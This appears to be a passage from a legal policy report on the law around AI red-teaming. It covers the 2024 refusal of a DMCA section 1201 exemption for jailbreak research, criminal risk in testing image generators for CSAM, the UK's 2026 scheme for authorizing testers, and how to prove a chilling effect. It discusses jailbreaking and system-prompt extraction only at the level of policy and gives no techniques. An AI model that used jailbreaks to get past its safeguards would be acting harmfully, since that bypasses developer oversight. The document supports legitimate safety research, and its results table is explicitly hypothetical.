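Perlmutter also refused the exemption because she thought section 1201 was unlikely to apply to the researchers' techniques, a reason that largely avoids this problem. If she was right, the contract posed a real legal threat but section 1201 did not. Her view of the techniques therefore mattered more to the refusal than her emphasis on contracts suggests.

A researcher can still abandon a project over a legal threat that turns out to be unfounded. NTIA considered legal uncertainty itself a burden on research. Perlmutter did not rule out that kind of harm, but she wanted either an objective basis for the fear or evidence of its effects, and found neither.

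### Whether the companies caused the harm

The researchers' complaints supported Perlmutter's view that the companies were responsible. They had objected that companies limited how much use of a model a researcher could buy, changed models without announcing it, stopped showing the numerical scores behind a model's choice of words, and did not always disclose which model was answering. These practices make research harder, but an exemption from section 1201 would not make companies more open.

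Perlmutter also relied on the academics' statement that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers". This was less than fair, because the academics added in the same sentence that legal risks under laws like section 1201 "compound this adverse effect". She quoted the whole sentence when she summarized their position, but only the first half when she decided what had caused the harm.

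Perlmutter applied her test strictly to *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks. The researchers left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment partly because repeated failed attempts to jailbreak it led to account suspensions. Perlmutter accepted this as some evidence that suspensions and rate limits harm research. But the researchers had not written that they would have evaded Baidu's restrictions if the law had allowed it, so she did not attribute the harm to section 1201. She reasoned similarly about Midjourney's bans of Reid Southen.

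The supporters conceded that terms of service are not locks, but argued that a company that discovers a breach of its terms may suspend the researcher, and that the suspension then acts as a lock. Perlmutter and NTIA both rejected this argument because neither considered opening a new account to be circumvention.

At the hearing, Geiger tried to separate the suspensions from the terms by pointing out that a company can suspend an account even if the user has broken no rule. That is true, but it supports Perlmutter's view that the underlying problem is companies' control of their platforms. Perlmutter blamed both "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms" and, more broadly, "third-party control" of closed systems. The broader explanation is more accurate, because even if a court refused to enforce a ban on jailbreaking, the company could still close the researcher's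 account.

The supporters also argued that researchers faced barriers besides losing an account. Companies block some prompts and answers, limit the number of requests, and restrict what researchers can see of a model's output. But these barriers could support an exemption only if at least one of them was a lock under section 1201, and Perlmutter doubted that the section applied to the ways researchers got around these barriers. NTIA disagreed only about system prompts, but that was enough for it to support an exemption.

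Perlmutter agreed that researchers do not necessarily need to show that anyone has threatened to sue them. But she doubted that a company could win under section 1201, so she gave more weight to the lack of concrete examples. Earlier exemptions had not required a cease-and-desist letter, as the supporters argued, but the supporters still needed some other evidence that section 1201 had affected particular research.

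### Whether an exemption would have helped

The exemption's supporters acknowledged that it would not have stopped a company from closing a researcher's account. But this alone cannot justify refusing it, because no section 1201 exemption overrides a contract, and the Office still recommends exemptions.

NTIA made this point with an example from 2021, when the security exemption still required researchers to obey all other laws. Perlmutter had agreed with the Justice Department that this condition could expose a researcher to heavy liability under section 1201 for a minor violation of an unrelated law. NTIA argued that user agreements raised the same problem. A researcher who breaks one may face only minor consequences for the breach itself but could face heavy liability under section 1201. An exemption would at least remove the section 1201 risk, and some researchers might accept the remaining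 risk of breaking the agreement.

The comparison works only if the AI research involves circumvention, as security research on locked devices often does. A researcher testing a hosted chatbot also needs continued access to the company's servers, whereas she could keep testing a device she had unlocked in her own laboratory whether or not the manufacturer approved.

The supporters' wording was also a problem because it kept the security exemption's condition about ownership or permission. Perlmutter pointed out that a researcher who already has the AI company's permission does not need an exemption, while one without it would not qualify.

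Perlmutter also had "significant reservations" about NTIA's proposal to remove the condition. Removing it would have created the first such exemption intended mainly for use on other people's servers, where researchers had no legal right to be. She would have had to consider the risk of abuse and the cost of the computing power needed to answer large numbers of prompts. Bearing that cost might make companies less willing to offer free or inexpensive services to the public. These concerns are reasonable, but they apply less to a researcher who pays for each request through an API.

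Perlmutter also worried that an exemption could harm the researchers it left out. If the Office exempted jailbreaking for trustworthiness research, a court might infer that jailbreaking for any other purpose violates section 1201, which she thought was probably wrong. The Office could have reduced this risk by stating in the rule that it took no position on whether section 1201 applied, but a company could still have cited the exemption as evidence that it did.

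### The officials who supported protection

The Justice Department's computer crime section sent its letter on April 15, 2024, two days before the hearing. The section compared testing for harmful outputs with computer security research and concluded that such testing "should be similarly exempted". It expected independent red teaming to be essential to the safety of AI systems. Its support suggested that the people who enforce computer-crime law did not see the research as a threat.

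Senator Warner, who preferred to expand the existing security exemption, wrote on May 24 to ask the Office to make sure that any exemption contained clear signs of good faith. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers answered that the safeguards in their wording already met this request.

Perlmutter said both letters stressed the value of the research, and she agreed that it was valuable. She also found that if the researchers' work did raise a copyright claim, all four factors courts use to identify fair use would favor them. But the statute does not allow an exemption simply because an activity is valuable and lawful. The researchers still had to show that section 1201 was interfering with their work.

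NTIA had a more formal role than the other two, because the law requires the Register to consult it and comment on its views. In its letter of September 24, NTIA said she should recommend the exemption if any of the barriers were locks, because the researchers had proved everything else. If none were, it said she should state that clearly so that researchers would know their legal position.

The two agencies also disagreed about how specific the researchers' evidence had to be. NTIA concluded that the academics' description of their experience and an open letter from more than 350 researchers and professionals, "taken as a whole", showed an adverse effect. Perlmutter called the academics' statements "vague", since they identified no project that anyone had dropped because of section 1201.

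The agencies disagreed partly because they had different concerns. NTIA had long worried that companies used access controls for purposes unrelated to copyright, such as resisting research into flaws in their products. It also believed that neither side in these proceedings usually had a reason to ask whether a barrier legally counted as an access control, so it wanted the Office to take a firmer position. Perlmutter emphasized the limits of her authority and wrote that refusing an exemption was not a judgment about the merits of the activity.

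NTIA got part of what it wanted. Perlmutter commented on each barrier, but she qualified several findings and did not give the researchers the simple assurance they had requested.

### How contracts affect other exemptions

In 2003, long before AI companies wrote their terms, the Register of Copyrights explained that someone who agrees to terms, gains access and then breaks the terms does not violate section 1201. That person would violate it only by hacking through a digital lock to avoid agreeing to the terms. NTIA cited this explanation to support its own view of AI companies' terms.

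The exemption for text and data mining shows how the Office handles contracts when there is clearly a digital lock. It allows researchers at nonprofit universities to break the encryption on films and e-books to analyze large collections by computer. The university must own each copy or have a license "without a time limitation on access", which excludes e-books that a library can use only during a subscription.

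Authors Alliance, which represents academic authors, objects that publishers use their license agreements with university libraries to take away rights scholars would otherwise have under fair use. A researcher may therefore qualify for the exemption but be unable to use it without breaking the library's contract.

These contracts make the exemption less useful, but they did not stop the Office from granting it. In 2024 Perlmutter recommended expanding it so that researchers could do their own projects on collections held at other universities. Unlike in Class 4, the encryption is an obstacle even without a contract. A university that buys DVDs can keep them even if the studio objects to its research, but it cannot copy the films for computer analysis without breaking the encryption. Section 1201 is then the main legal obstacle, and an exemption removes it.

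The supporters of that expansion also had more specific evidence. Lauren Tilton and Taylor Arnold, for example, wrote that they could combine television data from several institutions to study the medium's history over 50 years. Henry Alexander Wermer-Colan wanted to share Temple University's collection of banned books with scholars elsewhere. Perlmutter could see from this evidence which research the existing rule prevented, but she still allowed outside researchers only to use the collections remotely, not to receive copies.

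Contracts also limit some other exemptions. For example, people may unlock a phone to use it with a different carrier only if that carrier authorizes the connection. The Office has therefore been fairly consistent in holding that a contract can limit who may use an exemption, but that breaking a contract is not circumvention. Class 4 failed because Perlmutter did not find a lock that section 1201 was likely to protect, beyond the contracts and the companies' control of their servers.

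### What the Register left to others

Perlmutter suggested that AI research was "an area where Congress may wish to act" and that other agencies might have the authority to support it. She did not name an agency or propose a law. She went further on other subjects, noting that the Office had urged Congress to create permanent exemptions for repair and for people with disabilities.

Congress could create a permanent exemption from section 1201, whereas the Librarian can grant only temporary ones. It could also address the problem Perlmutter identified by limiting how companies enforce their terms against researchers. The Consumer Review Fairness Act already limits contract terms that restrict honest reviews.

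She also invited researchers to try again in the next rulemaking if they could show that section 1201 was affecting their work. Others have succeeded this way. In 2021 she rejected an exemption for repairing commercial and industrial equipment because the evidence was too thin. Public Knowledge and the repair company iFixit returned in 2024 with four detailed examples. She recommended an exemption for one of them, shop and restaurant food preparation equipment, but again rejected the broader class.

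AI researchers could take a similar approach. An example involving an encrypted model on a researcher's own phone would avoid the main weaknesses of Class 4.

### The 2027 rulemaking

The next opportunity came in June 2026, when the U.S. Copyright Office invited petitions for new exemptions and for renewals in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026). Both were due by August 24, 2026.

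On October 28, the Office issued a notice grouping the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. It is unconfirmed whether any class covers AI research. The Office's page on the proceeding names only Class 8, which concerns repair, and mentions that the classes also include the disputed exemption for medical devices. If none covers AI research, supporters of such an exemption have missed the petition deadline and will probably have to wait for the following cycle, whose exemptions would begin in October 2030.

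The security exemption is set for renewal, but renewal cannot change its terms. Extending it to cover bias, as Warner suggested, would require a petition for an expanded exemption.

The Register also intends to recommend renewing the exemption for text and data mining. The Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2026) reported that she acknowledged "license limitations" in doing so. The Office thus appears willing to keep that exemption even though contracts restrict its use.

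Supporters of new exemptions must submit their legal arguments and evidence by December 7, 2026. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. In 2024, Perlmutter found no sign that AI companies had used section 1201 to deter the kind of research that supporters of an exemption had described. If one of the new classes covers AI research, its supporters can cite OpenEvidence's 2025 suit against Pathway Medical, which included a DMCA claim and shows that a company may invoke the law over prompts. But the suit is weak evidence that section 1201 deters good-faith testing, because the defendant was a competitor and not a researcher.

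## Outputs that are illegal to produce even with the developer's permission

An AI company can let outsiders attack its model, but its permission does not protect them from statutes that punish making or possessing certain material. For AI testing, the most important of these are the laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the United States, someone who gets an image generator to produce CSAM could go to prison even if the developer asked her to do it, and so could the developer's own staff. A British law passed in 2026 allows the government to authorize testers, but the protection depends on further regulations.

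### Why permission does not help

Liability under the CSAM statutes, unlike liability under the CFAA and section 1201, does not depend on whether the developer gave permission. A prosecutor has to show what an image depicts and that the defendant knowingly made, received or possessed it.

The company also cannot waive other people's claims. If a model produces a sexual image of a real child, that child may be able to sue under a federal law that lets victims recover either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. Longpre and colleagues proposed company promises that would cover only civil claims, and asked governments for guidance on red teaming for illegal content.

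*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, concludes that a provider can be criminally liable for CSAM that users generate even if its terms of service prohibit generating it. The ban can even count against the provider, because it suggests the provider foresaw the risk. A single researcher who releases a model can be a provider in this sense, and hosting the model outside Germany does not guarantee protection from liability. The study recommends red teaming as one way to reduce the risk, so providers have a reason to run tests that other countries' laws may punish.

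### What US federal law prohibits

Two federal statutes matter most. Section 2252A of the federal criminal code covers sexually explicit images of real children, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real child. Section 1466A covers obscene images of child sexual abuse, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. Both concern images, so they rarely affect tests of text-only chatbots, although general obscenity law can apply to writing.

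In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down as unconstitutional a ban on sexual images that merely appeared to show minors, because it covered material that was neither obscene nor made by abusing a child. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and policy fellow at Stanford HAI, wrote that some AI-generated CSAM is protected speech but some is not, including faked sexual images of real teenage girls.

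The legal protection for non-obscene sexual images of invented children is of little use to a tester, who cannot know in advance what the model will produce. The face in an image may turn out to belong to a real child whose photographs were in the training data. Whether an invented image is obscene depends partly on community standards, which a jury applies after the fact.

A federal judge in Wisconsin ruled in 2025 that the Constitution protected a man's private possession of obscene AI-generated images. The judge relied on an older Supreme Court decision about obscene material kept at home. The ruling would not help most testers, because the judge let the charge of producing the images go ahead, and the protection for possession at home would not cover a laboratory. Pfefferkorn reported in *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that three of the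 four charges survived and the government appealed the dismissal of the fourth.

The penalties are much heavier than for most computer crimes. Producing an obscene image covered by section 1466A carries five to 20 years in prison, and so does receiving or distributing images covered by section 2252A. Both statutes also punish attempts, so a tester who asks for an illegal image may have broken the law even if the system refuses. She could argue that she wanted the safeguard to work, but a prosecutor could point to her efforts to defeat it.

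### How narrow the defenses are

Someone charged with possessing CSAM has a defense if she had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and let nobody else see them. The defense could protect a researcher who came across an image by accident, such as while auditing an image generator for racial bias. But it does not cover producing or distributing images, and a systematic test would usually need more than two results.

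A defendant can also defend against some charges under section 2252A by proving that no real child was used to make the image. That defense is unavailable if the image shows an identifiable child, and section 1466A has no equivalent. If the model was trained on photographs of abused children, a prosecutor might argue that real children were used to make the image. That argument could matter because many offenders use open-source models whose training data included such photographs, according to Mithani (2025), *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

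Normal research practice adds to the legal risk. A security researcher who finds a flaw usually sends the company proof and keeps a copy so that others can check the result. With CSAM, sending the proof could count as distribution and keeping the copy as possession, so the only safe way to report the flaw is to describe what happened in words.

### Why developers face the same risk

A developer that tests its own model has no special status under these statutes. Federal law protects online services when they report CSAM or preserve it for investigators, but not when they generate it on purpose. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that AI companies run a legal risk when they try to improve their models this way, even if their motives are sincere.

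When an outsider tests a hosted model, any image the model produces may remain on the company's servers. Once the company knows about apparent CSAM, it must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. A successful test could therefore lead to a report about the tester. Pfefferkorn expected platforms to report AI-generated images without trying to work out which ones the Constitution protects.

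The nonprofit Thorn builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. David Rust-Smith, a senior engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky.

Meta, Microsoft and other companies nevertheless committed in 2024 to Thorn's safety principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation, but did not explain how. Few companies discuss this work publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it companies do or whether it involves generating illegal images.

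### Indirect tests and what they miss

Testers can assess whether a model could produce illegal images without generating any, by checking separately for each ability it would need. Thorn suggests that a model that can depict both children and adult nudity can probably combine the two. A developer can therefore estimate the risk using only lawful images and try to remove one of the abilities, usually by filtering the training data.

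Researchers can test such a filter without generating anything illegal by using a harmless substitute. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described preliminary results from one such experiment to Mithani. Her team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children, and the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. This suggests that filtering alone may not be enough.

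Indirect tests cannot show how often a model would produce CSAM, how realistic the images would be, or whether its other safeguards would stop them. They can overstate the risk, because a model that can depict children and sexual content separately may still refuse to combine them. They can also miss a jailbreak that works only for the prohibited request. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or check whether a fix has worked.

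Developers can also work with an organization that may lawfully hold CSAM. Thorn does this, but its engineers have to wait for feedback from such partners whenever a model performs badly. NCMEC is the only group the federal government has authorized to handle CSAM, according to Mithani, so it would be hard to extend this arrangement to every developer, let alone every university laboratory.

### The United Kingdom's authorization scheme

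On November 12, 2025, the British government proposed amending its Crime and Policing Bill to give authorized testers a defense. British law already banned making or possessing CSAM, including AI-generated images. People who needed to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime had a defense, but they had to prove it in court. The minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that month that developers and safety organizations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing" (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025)).

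An earlier version of the bill would have let the government authorize tests only of image generators suspected of being built for abuse. The amendment extended this power to cover ordinary AI models and other kinds of illegal sexual material. Parliament passed it as sections 111 and 112 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

Section 111 covers investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether a technology can create it. The prohibited material includes CSAM, extreme pornography, and sexual images of adults made or shared without their consent. The list contains no offenses specifically about weapons information or personal data, so a tester worried about those laws would need other protection. The government can change the list by regulations.

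The act does not limit authorization to particular kinds of organization. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds CSAM online and works to have it removed. Government departments can also receive authorization. But the UK's AI Security Institute, the state body that studies risks from advanced AI, expects the government to approve only "a small number of organisations" (AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*). A university researcher could qualify under the act but may struggle to get approval.

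Most of the conditions have not been written yet. The regulations can set some of them, and the government can impose others on individual testers, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw an authorization. A group of AI and child safety experts will help design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' welfare. The regulations may also make breaking a condition an offense punishable by a fine. It is less clear whether a tester who broke one would also lose her defense to the underlying crime, which can carry a prison sentence.

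Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it only gives the government power to create the defense. Testers cannot use the defense until regulations approved by both houses of Parliament take effect. The government must then authorize each tester, which does not require a vote. Whether the government has made any regulations is unconfirmed.

Authorization could become more important under another part of the act, which creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning software made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. Offenders often adapt ordinary models in this way, and a researcher who downloaded an adapted model to study it could commit the offense without generating any images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) presents the testing defense as a way for approved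 organizations to possess such models. The offense was not yet in force in August 2026.

### Proposals in the United States

Arkansas is among the states whose laws on possessing CSAM make an exception for adversarial testing. These exceptions do not protect testers from federal prosecution, and a hosted test may involve people and servers in several states.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow law protecting red teaming for CSAM. She has also suggested that the Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute it, much as the department did for security research under the CFAA. The president could issue an executive order instead. Either would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could withdraw it. Withdrawal would be more dangerous for testers than under the CFAA, because charges under section 2252A have no time limit, and a tester who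 relied on the promise could still worry about prosecution 20 years later.

In January 2026, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page. xAI's chatbot Grok had just caused an international scandal by creating sexualized images of women and children at users' request. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that current law does not "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users. It is unconfirmed whether any member of Congress has introduced a bill to create a legal defense for well-meaning testers.

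In April 2026, OpenAI recommended similar protection in *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*. It said that states should protect good-faith safety research and red teaming, and that the federal government should clearly protect red teaming that involves images. The protection would exclude negligent or reckless conduct.

The same document recommends that states make sure their laws punish attempts to create CSAM by prompting a model, even when the model refuses. OpenAI points out that such laws could help the authorities act against people who "repeatedly test safeguards", which red teamers also do. If a state adopted the rule on attempts without the protection for research, testers would be worse off.

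### The case for a testing defense and the risks

Tens of millions of people use the major companies' AI models every day, and offenders can try methods that lawful testers avoid. Direct testing can reveal a weakness in time for the developer to fix it before release. Otherwise, the developer may learn about the weakness only after someone has used it to create sexual images of a real child.

How much the defense would help is uncertain. AISI accepts that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, especially of models that people download and modify. An offender can retrain a downloaded model after it has passed every test. The defense is therefore likely to help most with hosted products, where the company can keep adding safeguards.

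The main fear is that offenders would pose as safety researchers to escape prosecution. If an exception depended only on the tester's stated purpose, a defendant could claim after his arrest that he had been doing research. Britain's scheme reduces this risk by requiring approval before the test. Pfefferkorn has suggested limiting immunity to a company's employees and people under contract with it, which would also let investigators check a claim quickly.

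Testing can also cause harm even when everyone involved is honest. The images may show the faces of real children, including past victims of abuse, and a leak could put new material into circulation. Looking at the images may also harm the tester. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reject the argument that such images are relatively harmless because no child need be abused to make them.

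Strict rules on storage and deletion can reduce these harms but not remove them, so a law should allow direct tests only where testers cannot answer the question with lawful substitutes. Automated tools could also classify and delete most of the images before anyone saw them. But someone would still have to check that the tools worked, and developers cannot do that reliably without illegal material or a partner legally allowed to hold it.

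The safeguards against impostors also tend to exclude independent researchers. Under Pfefferkorn's suggestion, an outsider could test a model only under a contract with the company she wanted to examine, and the company could refuse the contract or limit what she published. Britain's scheme lets the government approve a charity without the developer's agreement. But if the model is hosted, the charity would still need an account, which the developer could close for a breach of the terms of service.

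## What would prove a chilling effect

A rule has a chilling effect when fear of legal consequences deters people from doing something lawful. Tim Boucher, who tests AI systems independently, told the Copyright Office that researchers' lack of a legal safe harbor had "a real chilling effect on this work". Claims like his are hard to check because much of the evidence would be research that nobody did.

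### Fear of a legal mistake

The standard legal account of chilling effects comes from Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), which starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. A researcher may be sure that her test is lawful but still worry that a judge will disagree, or that she cannot afford to prove she is right.

Schauer treated the decision whether to risk a lawsuit as a calculation. If a researcher thinks she has a 10% chance of being sued over a test and paying $50,000 in legal fees, and a 2% chance of also losing and owing $500,000, her expected cost is $5,000 plus $10,000. She will drop the test if it is worth less than $15,000 to her. Vague laws deter more lawful work because they make legal mistakes more likely. Schauer called a chilling effect "benign" when a law deters the conduct it forbids, and "invidious" when the law also deters protected conduct.

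### Following what others do

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney rejected this account in *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022). He argues that people who are unsure how to act mostly follow the social norm for the situation. Sometimes they keep quiet, but more often they say or do what others expect. A researcher might therefore avoid jailbreaking because her colleagues avoid it, without estimating the risk of a lawsuit. Kaminski and Witnov's *The Conforming Effect* makes a similar argument about surveillance, and adds that people may conform without knowing it.

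Penney's main evidence against Schauer is that people often don't know what the law says and rarely weigh the pros and cons as the theory assumes. One review of deterrence research found that deterrence has "modest to negligible" effects. But most of this research concerns crime, and a professor who asks her university's lawyers to read a contract before she starts a study is much more like Schauer's calculating speaker than a typical offender is.

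Penney also relies on his own study of Wikipedia, which found that people read fewer articles about terrorism after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about US government surveillance, although reading them was legal and the press reported no arrests for it. Penney concludes that fear of legal harm cannot explain the drop. That conclusion goes too far, because some readers may have feared that the government would wrongly suspect them. Penney himself accepts that Schauer's theory can cover people who avoid lawful activities because police surveillance might lead to a false accusation.

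If Schauer's theory is right, a clear ruling that jailbreaking is lawful should bring researchers back fairly quickly, but Penney's theory suggests they may stay away until their colleagues and employers treat jailbreaking as normal. It also suggests that evidence of a chilling effect may include altered projects as well as missing ones, such as a study of a downloaded Llama model by someone who would have preferred to test ChatGPT.

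### Other reasons research does not happen

Legislators want the CFAA to deter extortionists, so deterring them is not a chilling effect. A researcher who refuses to generate CSAM for a test is not chilled in Schauer's sense either, because she is right that the law forbids it. The public may lose a useful test, but only a change in the law would allow the test.

Terms of service are harder to classify. If a contract clearly forbids jailbreaking and a court would enforce it, a researcher who obeys has not misunderstood the law. The chilling effect would be on lawful work similar to what the contract forbids. She might give up an ordinary API audit that breaks no term, or withhold a review that the Consumer Review Fairness Act protects.

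The Register thought section 1201 unlikely to apply to most jailbreaks, so someone who abandons one for fear of the statute is afraid of the kind of error Schauer described. A contract may therefore prevent more research than section 1201 and still have a smaller chilling effect. Policymakers who care about lost research need to count both the research that is prohibited and the research that is chilled.

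Technical barriers hinder researchers whether or not they are afraid. A filter blocks a prompt, a rate limit slows an audit, and a closed account ends it. But a researcher who never starts because she expects to lose her account is responding to a threat. The company can carry out that threat without any legal process, so studies should record fear of a ban separately from fear of a lawsuit.

Lack of money or access can also stop a project. A small laboratory may be unable to pay for 100,000 API requests, or a company may not disclose which version of a model is answering. If either problem would have stopped the project anyway, removing the legal threat would not allow it to go ahead.

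### The four steps of proof

Someone who claims that a rule chilled a test needs to show that:

1. A lawful project existed, or somebody would probably have started one.
2. The researcher dropped it, narrowed it or left it unpublished.
3. Fear of a legal consequence was one of her reasons.
4. A particular rule caused that fear.

A grant application, a research protocol or working code can prove that a project existed, and successive drafts can show how it shrank, but ideas that nobody wrote down leave no such record. An email sent to a university lawyer at the time is better evidence of fear than a statement written years later to support a petition, when the researcher knows which answer would help. Researchers who conform without realizing it may also honestly report that the law did not influence them.

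Boucher's complaint addresses the third and fourth steps, because he blamed section 1201 for discouraging research. To prove a chilling effect, he would also have to identify work that he or someone else gave up.

The fourth step is usually the hardest, because a single act can carry several legal risks. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt could lose her account, breach her contract, and face claims under the CFAA and section 1201. Her university's lawyer may list these risks in one email and advise her to stop. She may follow the advice without ever considering which risk mattered most. If an interviewer later asks whether she would have continued without section 1201, she can only guess.

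The details of a case can sometimes show whether a statute or the terms of service deterred a researcher. A researcher who feared prison was probably deterred by a statute, since breach of contract is not a crime, while one who feared losing her account was probably deterred by the terms. A letter from the company may help identify the cause if it cites only one rule. If the researcher also abandoned the same test on a downloaded model, the hosted service's terms cannot fully explain her decision, though the downloaded model's license might.

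### Proof in the triennial rulemaking

The Copyright Office requires a preponderance of the evidence, which means the evidence must show that the ban on circumvention is "more likely than not" to harm lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years. The Office explained this standard in its 2017 study of section 1201, and the Library of Congress repeated the study's wording in its 2024 rule.

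In an October 2017 notice, the U.S. Copyright Office divided the question into elements. The class must include some copyrighted works, and the planned uses must be noninfringing. Users must be suffering adverse effects or be likely to suffer them, and the ban on circumvention must be the cause of those effects. The last two elements largely overlap with the four steps above, but the Office can act on predicted effects, so supporters don't always need to find a project that has already failed.

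A claim with several steps can fail the "more likely than not" standard even when the evidence for each step is fairly convincing. If the evidence makes each of the four steps 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The Office does not calculate probabilities this way, but a record can still fall short as a whole for the same reason. In 2024 the Register found that AI researchers had not met the standard.

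Courts have given the Library some latitude. Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the repair exemption because the Library had reasonably concluded that the repairs were likely fair use. If the Library refused an exemption based on mixed evidence, researchers would probably struggle to persuade a court that its conclusion was unreasonable.

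### Proof in court

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the plaintiffs argued that the US Army's surveillance of domestic groups chilled their speech. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because a subjective chill was no substitute for "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

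The Court applied the same rule in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and others challenged a law that let the government intercept communications between people in the United States and people abroad. Some of the lawyers said they could no longer discuss confidential matters by phone. The challengers lost because they could not show that the government had intercepted their calls or was likely to.

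A researcher has a better chance of establishing standing if a criminal statute appears to forbid the test itself. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a political group challenged an Ohio law against false statements in election campaigns. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because the group faced a credible threat of enforcement, even though Ohio was not prosecuting it.

In 2018 Judge Bates found that two of the researchers in *Sandvig*, who planned to test hiring websites with invented accounts, had standing to bring a free-speech challenge without waiting to be charged. They had described what they intended to do, the CFAA arguably prohibited it, and the threat of prosecution was credible. But at that stage the judge assumed their allegations were true, so his ruling did not prove that the CFAA had stopped research generally.

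Judges also disagree about how much evidence a plaintiff needs to win after establishing standing. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), six justices struck down a California rule requiring charities to disclose their major donors to the state, because the rule risked discouraging people from associating with the charities. Justice Sotomayor objected that the majority had not required proof of an actual burden. *Chill*, an article in the Texas Law Review, criticizes the Supreme Court for never adopting a clear test for either standing or proof, and argues that chilled speech alone should be enough to show a constitutional violation.

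These cases are less useful to a researcher who fears a company's terms. Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as an indirect result of "a governmental action". Anthropic is not part of the government, so a researcher cannot bring a First Amendment claim against it for banning jailbreaks.

### Proof in a legislature

Legislators can act on much weaker evidence. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that ordinary economic legislation may rest on "rational speculation", though laws that restrict speech need stronger support. Washington State's lawmakers did not have to show that anyone had abandoned a project before they excluded white hat research from their computer-crime law. They could reasonably decide that unnecessary protection would do less harm than leaving useful testing unprotected.

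Good evidence can still help legislators choose which law to change. If Congress created a permanent exemption from section 1201 but researchers were really afraid of losing their accounts, the exemption would do little.

### What an absence of lawsuits shows

Henderson and Lemley found in late 2024 that no AI developer had gone to court for money or an injunction over a breach of its terms. This could mean that testers face little risk, or that fear of being sued has kept people from testing. As Kenneth Karst explains in *Chilling Effect*, people who are afraid to speak never face prosecution and so cannot challenge the law.

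To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how many people openly took the risk. If 300 teams had published tests that clearly broke a company's terms and nobody had sued any of them, the risk to a similar team would probably be below 1%. The "rule of three", which divides three by the number of cases, gives that upper limit with about 95% confidence. With only three teams, the absence of lawsuits would be almost no evidence that the risk was low.

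Researchers publish jailbreaks, so companies have had people to sue, which is some evidence against a high risk of litigation. But the people who publish may work for universities with good lawyers, and a freelance tester could be an easier target. Court records also omit demand letters that ended a project, as well as bans that made a lawsuit unnecessary.

Even a low risk can have a chilling effect if the possible loss is large enough. In Schauer's calculation, a 1% chance of owing $5 million has the same expected cost as a 10% chance of owing $500,000. Some researchers may also overestimate the risk. An absence of lawsuits is therefore better evidence that companies rarely sue than that few researchers are afraid.

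### A hypothetical experiment

An experiment could separate the effects of contracts and statutes. *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) used a related method to study political speech. In online experiments, the researchers asked Americans for their views on gender and race and whether they would publish those views, and told some participants about a possible backlash. People expressed less conservative views when they knew their answers might be published.

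For AI testing, imagine that 800 researchers read the same plan to jailbreak a hosted chatbot and measure how often it writes racist job references. The plan comes with enough money and a working method. The experimenters randomly divide the researchers into four groups of 200:

- The no-threat group reads that the company has approved the work and that lawyers see no legal risk.
- The terms group reads that the contract forbids the work and that the company may close accounts or sue for breach.
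- The statute group reads that the contract permits the work but that a section 1201 claim is possible.
- The last group reads both warnings.

All 800 then say whether they would complete and publish the study. The results below are invented.

| Group | Would complete | Drop from the no-threat group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 160 of 200 (80%) | | |
| Terms of service | 132 of 200 (66%) | 14 points | 5 to 23 points |
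| Statute | 140 of 200 (70%) | 10 points | 2 to 18 points |
| Both | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20 points | 11 to 29 points |

The uncertainty comes from having only 200 people in each group. For the terms group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.66 × 0.34/200), or about 4.4 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8.6 points on either side of the 14-point drop.

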